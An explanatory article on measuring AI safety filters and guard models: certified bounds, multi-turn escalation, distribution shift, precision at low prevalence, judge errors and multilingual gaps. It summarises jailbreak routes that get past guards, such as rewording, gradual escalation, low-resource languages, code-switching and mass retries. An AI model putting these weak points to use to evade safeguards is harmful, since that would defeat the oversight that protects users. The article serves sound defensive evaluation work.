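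The researchers then used the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate 95 percent confidence lower bounds on the share of risky prompts in each distribution. For every model, the lower bound was at least 42 percent for email and at least 27 percent for code. For toxicity, it ranged from 14 percent for Qwen3-4B to about 90 percent for the worst model.

These are lower bounds on risk, but a miss-rate claim needs an upper bound. In the code task, BEAVER found 103 risky prompts and 54 safe ones for Qwen3-4B and could not decide on the other 143, so the risky share of the sample could be anywhere from 34 to 82 percent. Wadhwa and colleagues count undecided prompts as not risky, which keeps their lower bound valid. A developer who wanted to certify safety would have to count them as risky, and would often have little to report.

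The certificate also leaves out much ordinary use, since it covers only answers of at most 16 or 32 tokens, one setting for output randomness, one exact set of model weights, and jailbreak instructions from one bank. It relies on automatic checkers, such as a toxicity classifier. Running BEAVER requires the model's next-token probabilities, so customers cannot use it on most closed models. These tests examined models without any classifiers around them, so they measured trained refusals at most.

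### A certificate for small changes to a prompt

Random samples cannot establish a worst-case claim unless they cover all of S, but a mathematical argument can if S is small enough. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines S as all versions of a prompt in which an attacker has changed up to R tokens of the user's text. The attacker may know everything about the model but cannot alter the application's template.

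Their system hides most of the user's tokens at random, asks the model whether the remaining text is harmful, and repeats this many times. The majority verdict decides. If the system keeps k of N tokens each time, the chance that a selection contains none of R replaced tokens is

P₀ = C(N − R, k) / C(N, k)

The attacker can affect only the other votes, so replacing R tokens can change at most a share 1 − P₀ of all votes. For example, suppose a harmful prompt has 100 tokens, each selection keeps 10 of them, and 95 percent of votes are for "harmful". If an attacker replaces five tokens, about 42 percent of selections contain at least one replacement. Even if all those votes changed to "harmless", 53 percent would still be for "harmful". With six replacements the guaranteed share falls to 47 percent, so the certificate covers at most five.

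By this argument, the condition in Cheng and colleagues' algorithm is too weak. It requires the gap between the two vote shares to exceed 1 − 2P₀, but the gap needs to exceed 2 − 2P₀, so the resulting radii are too large. In the example, their condition would certify 24 replaced tokens, although an attacker who replaced that many could influence about 94 percent of the votes. The paper also reports that the defence cut the success rate of one type of automated attack from 84.2 to 1.2 percent, and that measurement doesn't depend on the condition.

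Even a correct certificate of this kind is limited. Rewording a request usually changes far more than five tokens in a hundred. The certificate guarantees that the verdict stays the same, not that the verdict was right, and each new prompt needs its own certificate. The guarantee is also not quite absolute, because the vote shares are estimates. Cheng and colleagues bound them using the Clopper–Pearson method, typically with a 0.1 percent chance of error.

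Another approach defines S inside the classifier. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained three toxicity classifiers and fitted boxes around each classifier's numerical representations of 10,000 toxic prompts. A classifier's last step is a weighted sum, so they could calculate the exact lowest score in each box. All three classifiers did well in ordinary tests, but each gave some points inside its boxes a score low enough to pass.

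It is unclear how much this matters in practice. The researchers cannot turn a point in a box back into text, so perhaps no prompt would produce it. The single box for one classifier also contained many harmless prompts, which a good classifier should score low. The result rules out a guarantee for the whole box, but it does not identify a working jailbreak.

### Bounds for conversations

Guarantees weaken quickly over a conversation. If the worst-case chance of staying safe is p in each turn, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for k turns is pᵏ. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, give an example with p = 0.95, where the guarantee falls to 60 percent after 10 turns and 8 percent after 50. A guarantee of at least 90 percent would hold for only two turns.

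Liu and colleagues try to improve on this with assumptions about how conversations develop. One is that conversations fall into clusters, or modes, and that staying within a mode is safer than moving between modes. Suppose each turn within a mode is at least 98 percent safe and each move is at least 90 percent safe. A 20-turn conversation with three moves then has a lower bound of 0.98¹⁷ × 0.9³, or about 52 percent, compared with 12 percent if every turn is counted at 90 percent. But an attacker has reason to force more moves, because each one lowers the bound. Liu and colleagues identified the modes from 500 safe conversations, which may not resemble conversations under attack.

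Their other assumption, "safety persistence", is that a turn has probability at least β of leaving the conversation safe and preserving most of its distance from the unsafe region. They present the resulting bound, βᵏ, as an improvement when β is greater than p, but β can't be greater than p under their definitions. Both probabilities cover the same states and attackers, and staying safe while keeping a distance can't be more likely than staying safe. For one model they estimated β at 0.79 and p at 0.78, a difference that sampling error could easily explain. Any real gain would have to come from the modes.

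They calculated bounds for six models and compared them with simulated attacks that escalated gradually from innocent questions:

| Model and number of turns | Simple bound pᵏ | Bound from Liu and colleagues | Measured safety under escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 5 turns | 44% | 55% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, 10 turns | 20% | 32% | 62% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, 20 turns | 1% | 2% | 22% |

Measured safety was above the bound in every case, but the bounds formally cover only attackers whose messages stay within five character edits of a reference message. Gradual escalation goes well beyond that limit, so these results do not guarantee that safety would stay above the bound under other attacks of the same kind.

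### When a perfect guard is possible

The strongest worst-case claim would be that the guard blocks every output the policy forbids and allows every other output. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (November 2026), Amer, Kinczel and Long treat a policy as a set of forbidden texts and a guard as a program that always stops with a verdict. They prove that if a language model can produce any finite text, a perfect guard exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine, for every text, whether it violates the policy.

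An algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard, which proves one direction. For the other direction, suppose someone has a perfect guard and wants to know whether a given text is forbidden. They can search through prompts and random seeds until they find a pair that makes the model produce that text. The search must end because the model can produce any text. They then give the prompt and the text to the guard and check its output. The search and the guard together form an algorithm that decides the policy, so a policy that no algorithm can decide has no perfect guard.

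If a policy is undecidable, every guard for it makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, engineers could in principle list them as exceptions, and the corrected guard would decide the policy. A guard that blocks all forbidden outputs therefore also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

A policy that bans a list of phrases is decidable, but a policy that bans programs that do something harmful when run is not. A program might carry out a long calculation and do harm only if the calculation finishes. Deciding whether that program is harmful means deciding whether the calculation finishes, and Turing's work on the halting problem showed that no algorithm can do this in every case.

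The theorem matters less for real filters than its title might suggest. Real models have a maximum output length, so they have finitely many possible outputs, and any finite set of forbidden outputs is decidable. A perfect guard therefore exists in principle, although finding it may be infeasible. For an undecidable policy, no single method can produce the right guard for every length limit.

The theorem also does not set a minimum average error, as Amer and colleagues show with a construction. For any distribution of outputs, a finite list of texts covers, say, 99.9 percent of the probability. A guard that allows only the permitted texts on that list never lets a forbidden one through, and it blocks a permitted text less than 0.1 percent of the time. For an undecidable policy, no general procedure can build such guards for every list. But the infinitely many errors can all fall on texts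 that almost never occur, so the theorem does not explain why a particular filter misses 5 percent of harmful requests.

But attackers may look for exactly those texts. Amer and colleagues let α be the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ the attacker's chance of getting a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the smallest loss that results. The expected loss per use is then at least ασλ, however low the average error is. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time and causes $1 million of damage, the expected loss is at least $50 per use. Amer and colleagues recommend replacing a rule of the form "never output X", where X depends on meaning or effect, with a tolerated error rate for a stated distribution of use and a stated adversary.

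### The cost claim

Defining an adversary means stating their budget and what counts as success. A cost claim might be that a skilled person with a week and $1,000 has at most a 10 percent chance of getting usable instructions. A finding that experts attacked the filter for a thousand hours without success is evidence for such a claim, but it doesn't establish how likely the next attacker is to succeed.

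The Clopper–Pearson method can be applied to a sample of attackers. If 20 people each spend a week attacking a filter and all fail, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is 14 percent. This assumes that the 20 worked independently and were a random sample of the attackers the claim covers, but hired testers are rarely a random sample. A total number of hours is harder to use, because one person's successive hours are not independent trials.

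Past failed attacks can also be a poor guide to future ones, because once somebody publishes a jailbreak, people who could never have found it can copy it. Kezins and colleagues similarly point out that, in red-teaming generally, an untried attack may work even if every attack testers tried has failed. A claim about cost to the attacker therefore depends on the methods known at the time of testing. More effort also usually brings more success, so testing at a single budget doesn't show how the filter performs at other budgets.

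## The input distribution

An average miss rate applies to the distribution P from which testers drew their harmful requests. The requests that a filter receives in use follow another distribution, Q. Statisticians call this difference distribution shift.

### Three kinds of shift

Suppose a company's filter blocks requests for help making illegal drugs, and the company tested it on 2,000 requests, half of them harmful. Any of these could then change:

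- Wording or topic: the test requests named well-known drugs, but users start asking about a new synthetic drug by its street name.
- Share of harmful inputs: half of the test requests were harmful, but in use perhaps one in 10,000 is.
- Policy: a country legalises home-grown cannabis, and the company decides to allow advice on growing it. The requests stay the same, but blocking them is now an error.

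Changes in distribution are usually classified as covariate shift, label shift or concept shift. Let x be an input and y the correct verdict on it. In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. Real changes often combine these. For example, a fashion for a new drug would change what people ask about and probably also raise the share of harmful requests.

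### How far the error can move

There is a simple limit on how much damage a shift can do. Give each case a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 if the filter's verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. The average loss can then change by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions:

|error on Q − error on P| ≤ TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|

Here z is an input together with its correct verdict. When the distribution changes from P to Q, the error changes by the sum of (Q(z) − P(z)) × loss(z) over all z. The error rises most if the filter is wrong on every case that has become more common and right on every case that has become rarer. The rise then equals the total probability that the more common cases have gained, which is the total variation distance between P and Q. By the same argument, the error can fall by at most this distance.

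For a miss rate, P and Q cover only harmful requests. If the policy changes but the inputs do not, the distance over all cases is the share of inputs whose correct verdict has changed.

Developers can rarely calculate this distance for text, because nobody knows the probability of every possible prompt. They can sometimes limit it by looking at where requests come from. Suppose 95 percent of harmful requests resemble the tested ones, of which the filter misses 1 percent. The other 5 percent come from an untested source, such as a new app for students. The distance is then at most 0.05, so the overall miss rate can't exceed 6 percent. If the filter misses 40 percent of the harmful requests from the app, the overall rate is

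(0.95 × 1%) + (0.05 × 40%) = 2.95%.

A developer could truthfully report an overall miss rate of about 3 percent without disclosing that the filter misses 40 percent of harmful requests from the app. If the app's share of harmful requests grew to 30 percent, the overall miss rate would rise to 12.7 percent without any change to the filter.

### When harm is rare

If only the share of harmful inputs changes, a filter keeps its miss rate and its false-block rate. What changes is its precision, the share of its blocks that are correct. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, gives the formula. With prevalence π (the share of inputs that are harmful), catch rate c and false-block rate b,

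precision = πc / (πc + (1 − π)b).

Take a filter that catches 95 percent of harmful requests and blocks 0.05 percent of harmless ones:

| Harmful requests | Correct blocks per million requests | False blocks per million requests | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 250 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 495 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 500 | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 500 | 16% |

A developer whose test set is half harmful requests could say that 99.9 percent of the filter's blocks are correct. If only one request in 10,000 is harmful, about five in six of the same filter's blocks are mistakes. The filter may still be good, since it blocks only one harmless request in 2,000. But if the developer suspended an account after every block, it would mostly suspend innocent users.

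Precision on real traffic can be very low. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) ran seven guard models on 3,000 randomly sampled prompts from Polish users. Annotators then checked the flagged prompts against each model's own policy. Precision ranged from 7.8 percent for Llama Guard 3 1B, a small model from Meta, to 77.7 percent for one of the researchers' own models. That model flagged only 2.8 percent of prompts, and a model can achieve high precision by flagging little. Nobody checked the prompts that no model had flagged, so the miss rates are unknown.

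Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested three of the same models on Polish datasets with a far higher share of harmful texts. They scored the models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of harmful cases caught. On a set that was 43.7 percent harmful, HerBERT-PL-Guard scored 0.816 and Bielik Guard 0.475, whereas on the user prompts HerBERT-PL-Guard's precision was less than half of Bielik Guard's. Górski and colleagues conclude that both results are correct for their own traffic and that neither ranking carries over to the other. The datasets also differ in wording and labels, so prevalence probably explains only part of the reversal. Górski and colleagues also note that on a benchmark in which 97 percent of prompts concern crime, a program that marked every text as crime would score 0.910 on one version of F1.

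The kind of harmless input matters as much as the amount. At one fixed setting, Górski and colleagues' filter blocked 5.5 percent of ordinary safe texts, 10.2 percent of the harmless posts in a cyberbullying test, and 85.5 percent of the posts that moderators had left up on a Polish social media site, where swearing is common. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect. When 2 percent of cases were attacks, one detector's precision was 11.7 percent if the remaining cases were all ordinary and 3.9 percent if they were all hard.

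*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends that developers state the prevalence they assume, report precision over a plausible range of prevalences, and adjust false-alarm rates to the harmless traffic they expect in use.

### New wording and new topics

A filter's verdict can change with the wording even when the meaning doesn't. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, used a small language model to reword AI responses and gave the reworded versions to six guard models. They counted a response as flipped if at least one rewording reversed the guard's verdict. Fewer than 1 percent of the responses that a guard had confidently called safe flipped. For responses confidently called unsafe, the figure was between 36 and 75 percent, depending on the guard.

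A harmful answer that a filter blocks may therefore pass if slightly reworded. The rates could be somewhat too high, because the same small model reworded the answers and checked that they kept their meaning, and it may have accepted some versions that were milder.

Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guard to give all versions of a response the same score, which cut the average flip rate by 45 to 81 percent. The benefit carried over only partly to styles absent from training, such as legalese and pirate talk. For the larger Llama Guard model, flips fell from 58 to 37 percent among confidently unsafe responses but rose from 6 to 10 percent among confidently safe ones.

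A filter's performance also depends on the topic. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared 19 guard models across eight domains, and the F1 of one, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail, ranged from about 28 to 80 percent. New topics appear after a test is over. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes six new threats to a filter in production, three of which no public benchmark had covered.

A classifier can fail almost completely when several features of the input change at once. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes a contest in which teams had to decide whether an AI model's written reasoning was safe. One of Condrey's classifiers had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes) of 0.834 on validation data, which resembled its training data, but only 0.448 on the contest's test data. Flipping a coin would score about 0.5 if the classes were equal in size.

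The training texts were in one language and typically 8,000 to 12,000 characters long. The test texts averaged 424 characters and were in more than 15 languages. Length and language changed together, so this result does not show how much of the fall each caused.

Condrey argues that validation on familiar data favours features that stop working after a shift. The contest results only partly support this. Validation scores were far higher than test scores for all four methods that had both, but the two methods that did best in validation also did best on the test. A different approach reached 0.640. It counted a text as unsafe only if the user's query was harmful and the text contained no refusal.

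### A different policy

A filter usually applies the policy behind its training data, which may not be the policy of the company that deploys it. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) name this mismatch as one of two common reasons safety classifiers fail in use. They built an add-on that estimates when a classifier's verdict conflicts with the deployer's policy and corrects some of those verdicts. In the best case, it caught 81 percent of the unsafe content the classifier had missed, without retraining.

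*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) isolates the effect by keeping an image the same and changing the policy so that the correct verdict reverses. A classifier with one built-in policy gives the same verdict both times, so one of its two verdicts must be wrong.

The games platform Roblox has an unusually detailed policy. Its 25 categories of violation include political figures, religious content and directing users to other platforms. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, wrote a test set of 2,872 examples for this policy, which company experts labelled. They ran seven models on it and on public benchmarks such as BeaverTails:

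| Model | F1 on BeaverTails | F1 on the Roblox test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 69.7% | 3.5% |
| WildGuard | 84.4% | 15.1% |
| NemoGuard | 77.6% | 23.6% |
| BingoGuard | 86.4% | 25.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 84.8% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o | 83.8% | 66.3% |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 87.3% | 79.6% |

A guard that passes a polite question about a president is right under most policies but may be wrong under Roblox's, so the low scores don't show that these models are bad at applying their own policies. Roblox's own model also had an advantage, because Nandwana and colleagues had trained it on about 174,000 synthetic examples whose prompts a language model wrote from a policy document. A version trained without those examples scored 20.3 percent, so the full model's 79.6 percent is a result for a policy that its training covered.

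Some newer guard models read the policy as part of their prompt, which should let a developer change the rules without retraining. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations and three policies for each. The model had to list every rule that the conversation violated, and the table shows how often its list was exactly right. GPT-OSS-Safeguard is an open-weight guard from OpenAI designed to read policies.

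| Type of policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5 | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | The same guard, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 16 | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 29 | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| The same structure, with invented concepts | 33 | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

The guard did much better on exceptions when it judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already picked out, so much of its difficulty seems to come from combining rules. Invented concepts were hard for it in both setups.

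An exact match is a demanding standard because a typical conversation in the test broke five to seven rules. A filter needs to detect only one of them to block the conversation, so these models would do better as filters than they do in the table. OpenAI has also released stronger models since GPT-5.5. Even so, a developer who edits the policy text shouldn't assume that the old miss rate still applies.

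### Public benchmarks and newly written prompts

Developers often quote results on public benchmarks, which differ from a customer's traffic in all of these ways. Models may also have trained on the benchmark prompts. One way to check is to write new prompts and compare the results.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0 percent of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8 percent of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was much less accurate on the public prompts, at 56.2 percent, but its accuracy fell less, to 49.7 percent on the new ones.

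These are accuracy figures, and the two sets had different shares of harmful prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. This difference does not explain Qwen3Guard's fall, because Young's totals imply that it caught about 90 percent of the harmful public prompts and at most 36 percent of the harmful new ones.

The cause of the drop is harder to establish. Young suspects that some models had trained on the public prompts but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. Young also wrote the new prompts in styles that seemed likely to succeed, often presenting a harmful request as a business or research question. In one, a self-described vendor asks how to get into a company's vendor database. Some policies would allow that question, so part of the drop may come from a disagreement about policy.

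*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much such disagreements matter. The researchers compared seven models, including their own, on requests from four public benchmarks and a new in-house test set. With the original public labels, six of the seven had a higher F1 on the new requests than on the public ones. The researchers then had two AI models check the public labels against their policy, and removed the 16 percent of public requests where both models disagreed with the label. Every model's average score on the remaining public requests rose, and all seven then scored lower on the new set than on the public one, by 5 to 14 percentage points.

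Whether the new requests looked easier or harder therefore depended on how the researchers handled the policy. Both comparisons are imperfect, because the two models that checked the labels were also among the seven tested, and because disputed cases are probably harder than average, so removing them would raise scores even if their labels were correct. Most of the removed requests were labeled "harmful", and their removal eliminated 31 percent of all requests with that label. If the checks were right, a filter that followed the researchers' policy perfectly would appear to miss almost a third of the harmful requests in these benchmarks.

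### The judge's own envelope

In large tests, another language model usually judges the answers, and researchers validated that judge on a particular distribution too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) evaluates four such judges on the results of attacks. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models by five methods, from plain prompting to automated jailbreaks, and people labelled 6,642 of the outputs.

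On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges were only slightly more accurate than chance. Their accuracy varied with the attack, the topic and the model under attack. On answers to plain harmful requests, one judge was right 45 percent of the time for one model and 58 percent for another. On some requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently wrong.

These cases were unusually hard because people labelled only outputs that a fifth judge had flagged as harmful. The labellers agreed with that judge on just 22 percent of them. Plain refusals, which are common and should be easy to judge, seldom reached the labellers, so the judges' accuracy over all outputs would be higher. But testers count flagged outputs as successful attacks, so errors among them directly affect the reported results.

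Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from the judge's errors. One of the five methods tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, then 10,000 attempts would produce about ten false successes. In one of the study's comparisons, this method had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for the judge's errors and the lowest afterwards.

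Judge errors can also swamp a filter's miss rate. Suppose that 1 percent of the answers in a test are truly harmful answers that the filter let through. The judge recognises 90 percent of harmful answers but also flags 5 percent of harmless ones. The reported miss rate is then

(0.01 × 90%) + (0.99 × 5%) = 5.85%.

A filter twice as bad, with a true rate of 2 percent, would have a reported rate of 6.7 percent, so the test would barely distinguish the two filters. A developer should therefore have people check a random sample of the judge's verdicts from the same test, including answers marked as harmless, and publish both of the judge's error rates.

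### What a developer should state

No developer can write down the full distribution of inputs behind a figure, but a short description would let customers compare the test with their own traffic:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Source | The product, users or datasets that supplied the inputs, and any known sources that the test left out |
| Dates | The period the inputs come from, and the date of the test |
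| Topics | The number of harmful cases and the miss rate for each topic, and what kinds of harmless input the test included |
| Prevalence | The share of harmful inputs in the test, the share expected in use, and the precision at several shares |
| Policy version | The exact policy text behind the labels, and whether the filter had trained on that policy |
| Sampling method | Whether the inputs are a random sample, a hand-picked set or newly written, and how many are independent |

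*SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, handles prevalence well. It gives precision at assumed prevalences of 1, 5 and 10 percent, and calculates each figure from the pessimistic ends of the confidence intervals for the catch rate and the false-block rate. Ovalle and colleagues advise users of their filter to choose its threshold using a labelled sample of their own conversations, because its false-block rate on those conversations may differ from the published one.

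## Languages, scripts and dialects

The inputs a filter receives in use can also differ from its test inputs in language. When a product document lists the languages a filter supports, "supports" could mean any of four things:

1. The filter accepts text in the language and returns a verdict.
2. The filter's training data included the language.
3. The developer tested the filter in the language.
4. The developer tested it and found error rates close to those in English.

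Developers can train a filter in many more languages than they test. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weight guard model that Astroware AI trained in English and 46 other languages. The main multilingual test covered 16 of the 46. For 14 of those, the smaller version's error rates, averaged by language group, were at most two percentage points higher than in English.

### What a list of languages leaves open

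Naming a language does not specify how people write it. Hindi speakers may use the Devanagari script, spell Hindi words in Latin letters (transliteration), or mix Hindi and English in one message (code-switching). HaloGuard's developers had their translation model write Hindi only in Devanagari, and each translated training example is in a single language. They say the guard only partly covers mixed-language attacks, including those that mix Hindi and English.

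Script alone can change a classifier's output. In an early design, the same developers translated only the harmful training examples, so the guard learned to associate non-Latin script with harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with high confidence. Translating harmless examples as well reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Even when testing a single language, a developer may have to choose a dialect and a script. Cantonese, for example, has about a dozen spoken dialects and no standard written form, and people write it in either traditional or simplified Chinese characters. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a Canadian team chose the Hong Kong dialect in traditional characters. The team had to correct the machine translations heavily because they kept drifting into Mandarin.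 The test results therefore apply to one written form of Cantonese.

The team also judged the answers by Canadian law, which changed the correct verdict for some of them. One prompt concerned copying a poem by T. S. Eliot, whose copyright in Canada expired in 2016. Even when a request is translated perfectly, it can be harmful in one country and legal in another.

Code-switching is a serious weakness in some guard models and a minor one in others. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, tested six multilingual guards on attack prompts that mix languages, and the guards' F1 scores ranged from 53 to 93 percent. A customer could not have predicted these scores from the number of languages each guard supports, since the lowest-scoring guard lists 29 and one that scored 91 percent lists 17.

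### Refusals in ten languages

In 2023, several research groups found that models' trained refusals weakened in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. Deng and colleagues built MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English prompts with translations into nine languages, including Chinese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. Yong and colleagues reported this weakness in GPT-4 in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. Many researchers came to expect that the less training text a language had, the weaker a model's refusals would be.

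Zhang, Patel and colleagues at Stanford (2026) tested this expectation on MultiJail itself in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They ran 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, mostly small, fast versions, at up to four settings for output randomness each, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each of the ten languages, producing 1.9 million responses in total. GPT-5.2 graded them. Two of the researchers checked 300 of the grades and agreed with GPT-5.2 on whether a response was safe 93 and 97 percent of the time.

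A raw failure rate does not reveal whether the model, the prompt or the language caused a failure. To separate these causes, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. The probability that model j responds safely to prompt i in language L is

P(safe) = σ(αᵢ [(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

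The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50 percent. The other symbols are:

- θⱼ, the model's general tendency to respond safely, and δⱼL, its adjustment for the language
- βᵢ, the difficulty of the prompt in English
- γL, the difficulty that the language adds to all prompts
- τᵢL, any further difficulty of this prompt in this language
- αᵢ, how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones

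For English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. In an invented example, a prompt has α = 1 and β = 0, and a model has θ = 2. In English the model responds safely with probability σ(2), or 88 percent. If Swahili has γ = 0.3 and the model's δ is −0.3, the probability falls to σ(1.4), or 80 percent. If this particular prompt also has τ = 3 in Swahili, the probability falls to 17 percent. That one prompt would barely change a rate averaged over all Swahili prompts.

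The real estimates of τ varied widely from prompt to prompt. Language and type of harm together explained only 8 percent of the variation. The highest values were concentrated in prompts about physical crimes, such as theft, and in the languages with the least training text. Some of these high values came from faults in the test. Native speakers rated 945 of the translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found noticeable problems in 11 percent. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it. But translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the overall variation in τ.

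### The configurations that were least safe in English

English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok models, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Anthropic's five. Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0 percent of the English prompts and 12.3 percent of the Bengali ones. OpenAI's models often followed the older pattern and did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

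Some of the 22 configurations are the same model at different settings. Counting each model once, at the standard setting, 6 of 16 were least safe in English, which is nearly the same share. Which configurations show the pattern also depends on the prompts. On a second set of translated prompts, 22 of 53 configurations were again least safe in English, but they included eight OpenAI configurations that had not shown the pattern on MultiJail and eight fewer Grok configurations.

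A model might seem safer in Javanese only because it fails to understand the request. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok and found that removing the responses where it misunderstood changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point. Prompts written in English might also become less effective when translated. The second test set does not rule this out, because its prompts were also translated from English. The differences between companies are better evidence against it, since every model received the same translations. The researchers cannot explain why English was the weak point.

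They also found that models answered less consistently in low-resource languages, so the same prompt was more likely to get a refusal on one attempt and help on another. A tester who sends each prompt once will get a noisier estimate in those languages, and an attacker using them has more to gain from retrying.

### Predicting an untested language

The study also measured how well results in some languages predict results in another. The researchers fitted their statistical model to nine languages, predicted whether responses in the tenth would be safe, and repeated this for each language. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe response received a higher predicted chance of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5. The predictions averaged 0.875, compared with 0.701 for a prediction based only on each model's overall record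 in the other languages.

A developer could use such predictions to decide which prompts to test first in a new language, but not to determine the miss rate. AUC measures only whether the predictions are in the right order. Suppose α is 1 and a model misses 5 percent of a group of equally difficult requests in English. If a new language adds one unit of difficulty to every request, the miss rate for this group rises to 12.5 percent, but the AUC doesn't change because the predictions stay in the same order.

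The only way to get a miss rate for a new language is to test in that language. Adding a fixed penalty to the English miss rate would not work, because the penalty would have the wrong sign for Grok on MultiJail and could be much too small for other models.

### The joint test by national institutes

Government AI institutes and offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom jointly ran such a test. They gave prompts in ten languages to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, and translated more than 6,000 prompts for the test. The test dates from early 2025, so both models are old, and the report does not identify which model produced which results.

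Across the languages, human annotators judged an average of 85.1 percent of one model's responses and 73.7 percent of the other's to be safe and relevant. The remainder is not a miss rate, because some prompts were harmless and a response could fail by being irrelevant. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, by at most about 10 to 15 percent.

The differences were larger within particular types of harm. Resistance to jailbreaks was the weakest category, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time. In Swahili the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a category. On privacy, English scored lower than the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. A single rate for each language would hide these differences, as well as gaps in coverage such as the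 lack of jailbreak prompts in the Cantonese test.

A language model also judged the same responses. Its judgments differed from the human annotators' on 18.9 percent of responses in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu, 10.6 percent in Mandarin, 8.9 percent in Farsi, 8.3 percent in French and 6.7 percent in Korean. In the other four languages, including English, the judgments differed on 5 percent or less.

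Most often, the automated grader and the human annotator disagreed because a response began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one example, a user had a lock of hair from a named person and asked whether they could run a DNA test on it. The model's answer covered what the test would require and included advice to consult a lawyer. The automated grader accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human annotator rejected it because it helped the user go ahead.

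The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the first account of the exercise, reports that the automated results looked fairly similar across languages until people reviewed them. In Japanese, the rate of disagreement between human and automated graders was larger than the gap between the models' results in English and in any other language. Some of these disagreements may cancel out in the total, but a developer who reports rates by language also needs to know the grader's error rates in each language. The human verdicts were also imperfect, because most languages had few annotators and Vij and colleagues based their results on a single run.

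### Guard models on African languages

These two studies mainly measured trained refusals. Guard models learn from separate data and can be weak in different languages. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guard models in ten African languages. The test cases began with questions from 155 health workers, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries. GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules for each question. Other models then wrote one conversation in which an assistant followed the rules and one in which it broke them. After machine translation and quality checks, 2,307 test cases remained in the African languages.

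The table gives F1 scores when everything was in English, when only the conversation was in an African language, and when the policy was too:

| Guard model | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2% | 44.5% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7% | 30.3% | 41.8% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3% | 60.5% | 60.9% |
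| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8% | 69.9% | 67.0% |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1% | 67.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 97.3% | 84.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 95.1% | 81.5% | 52.0% |

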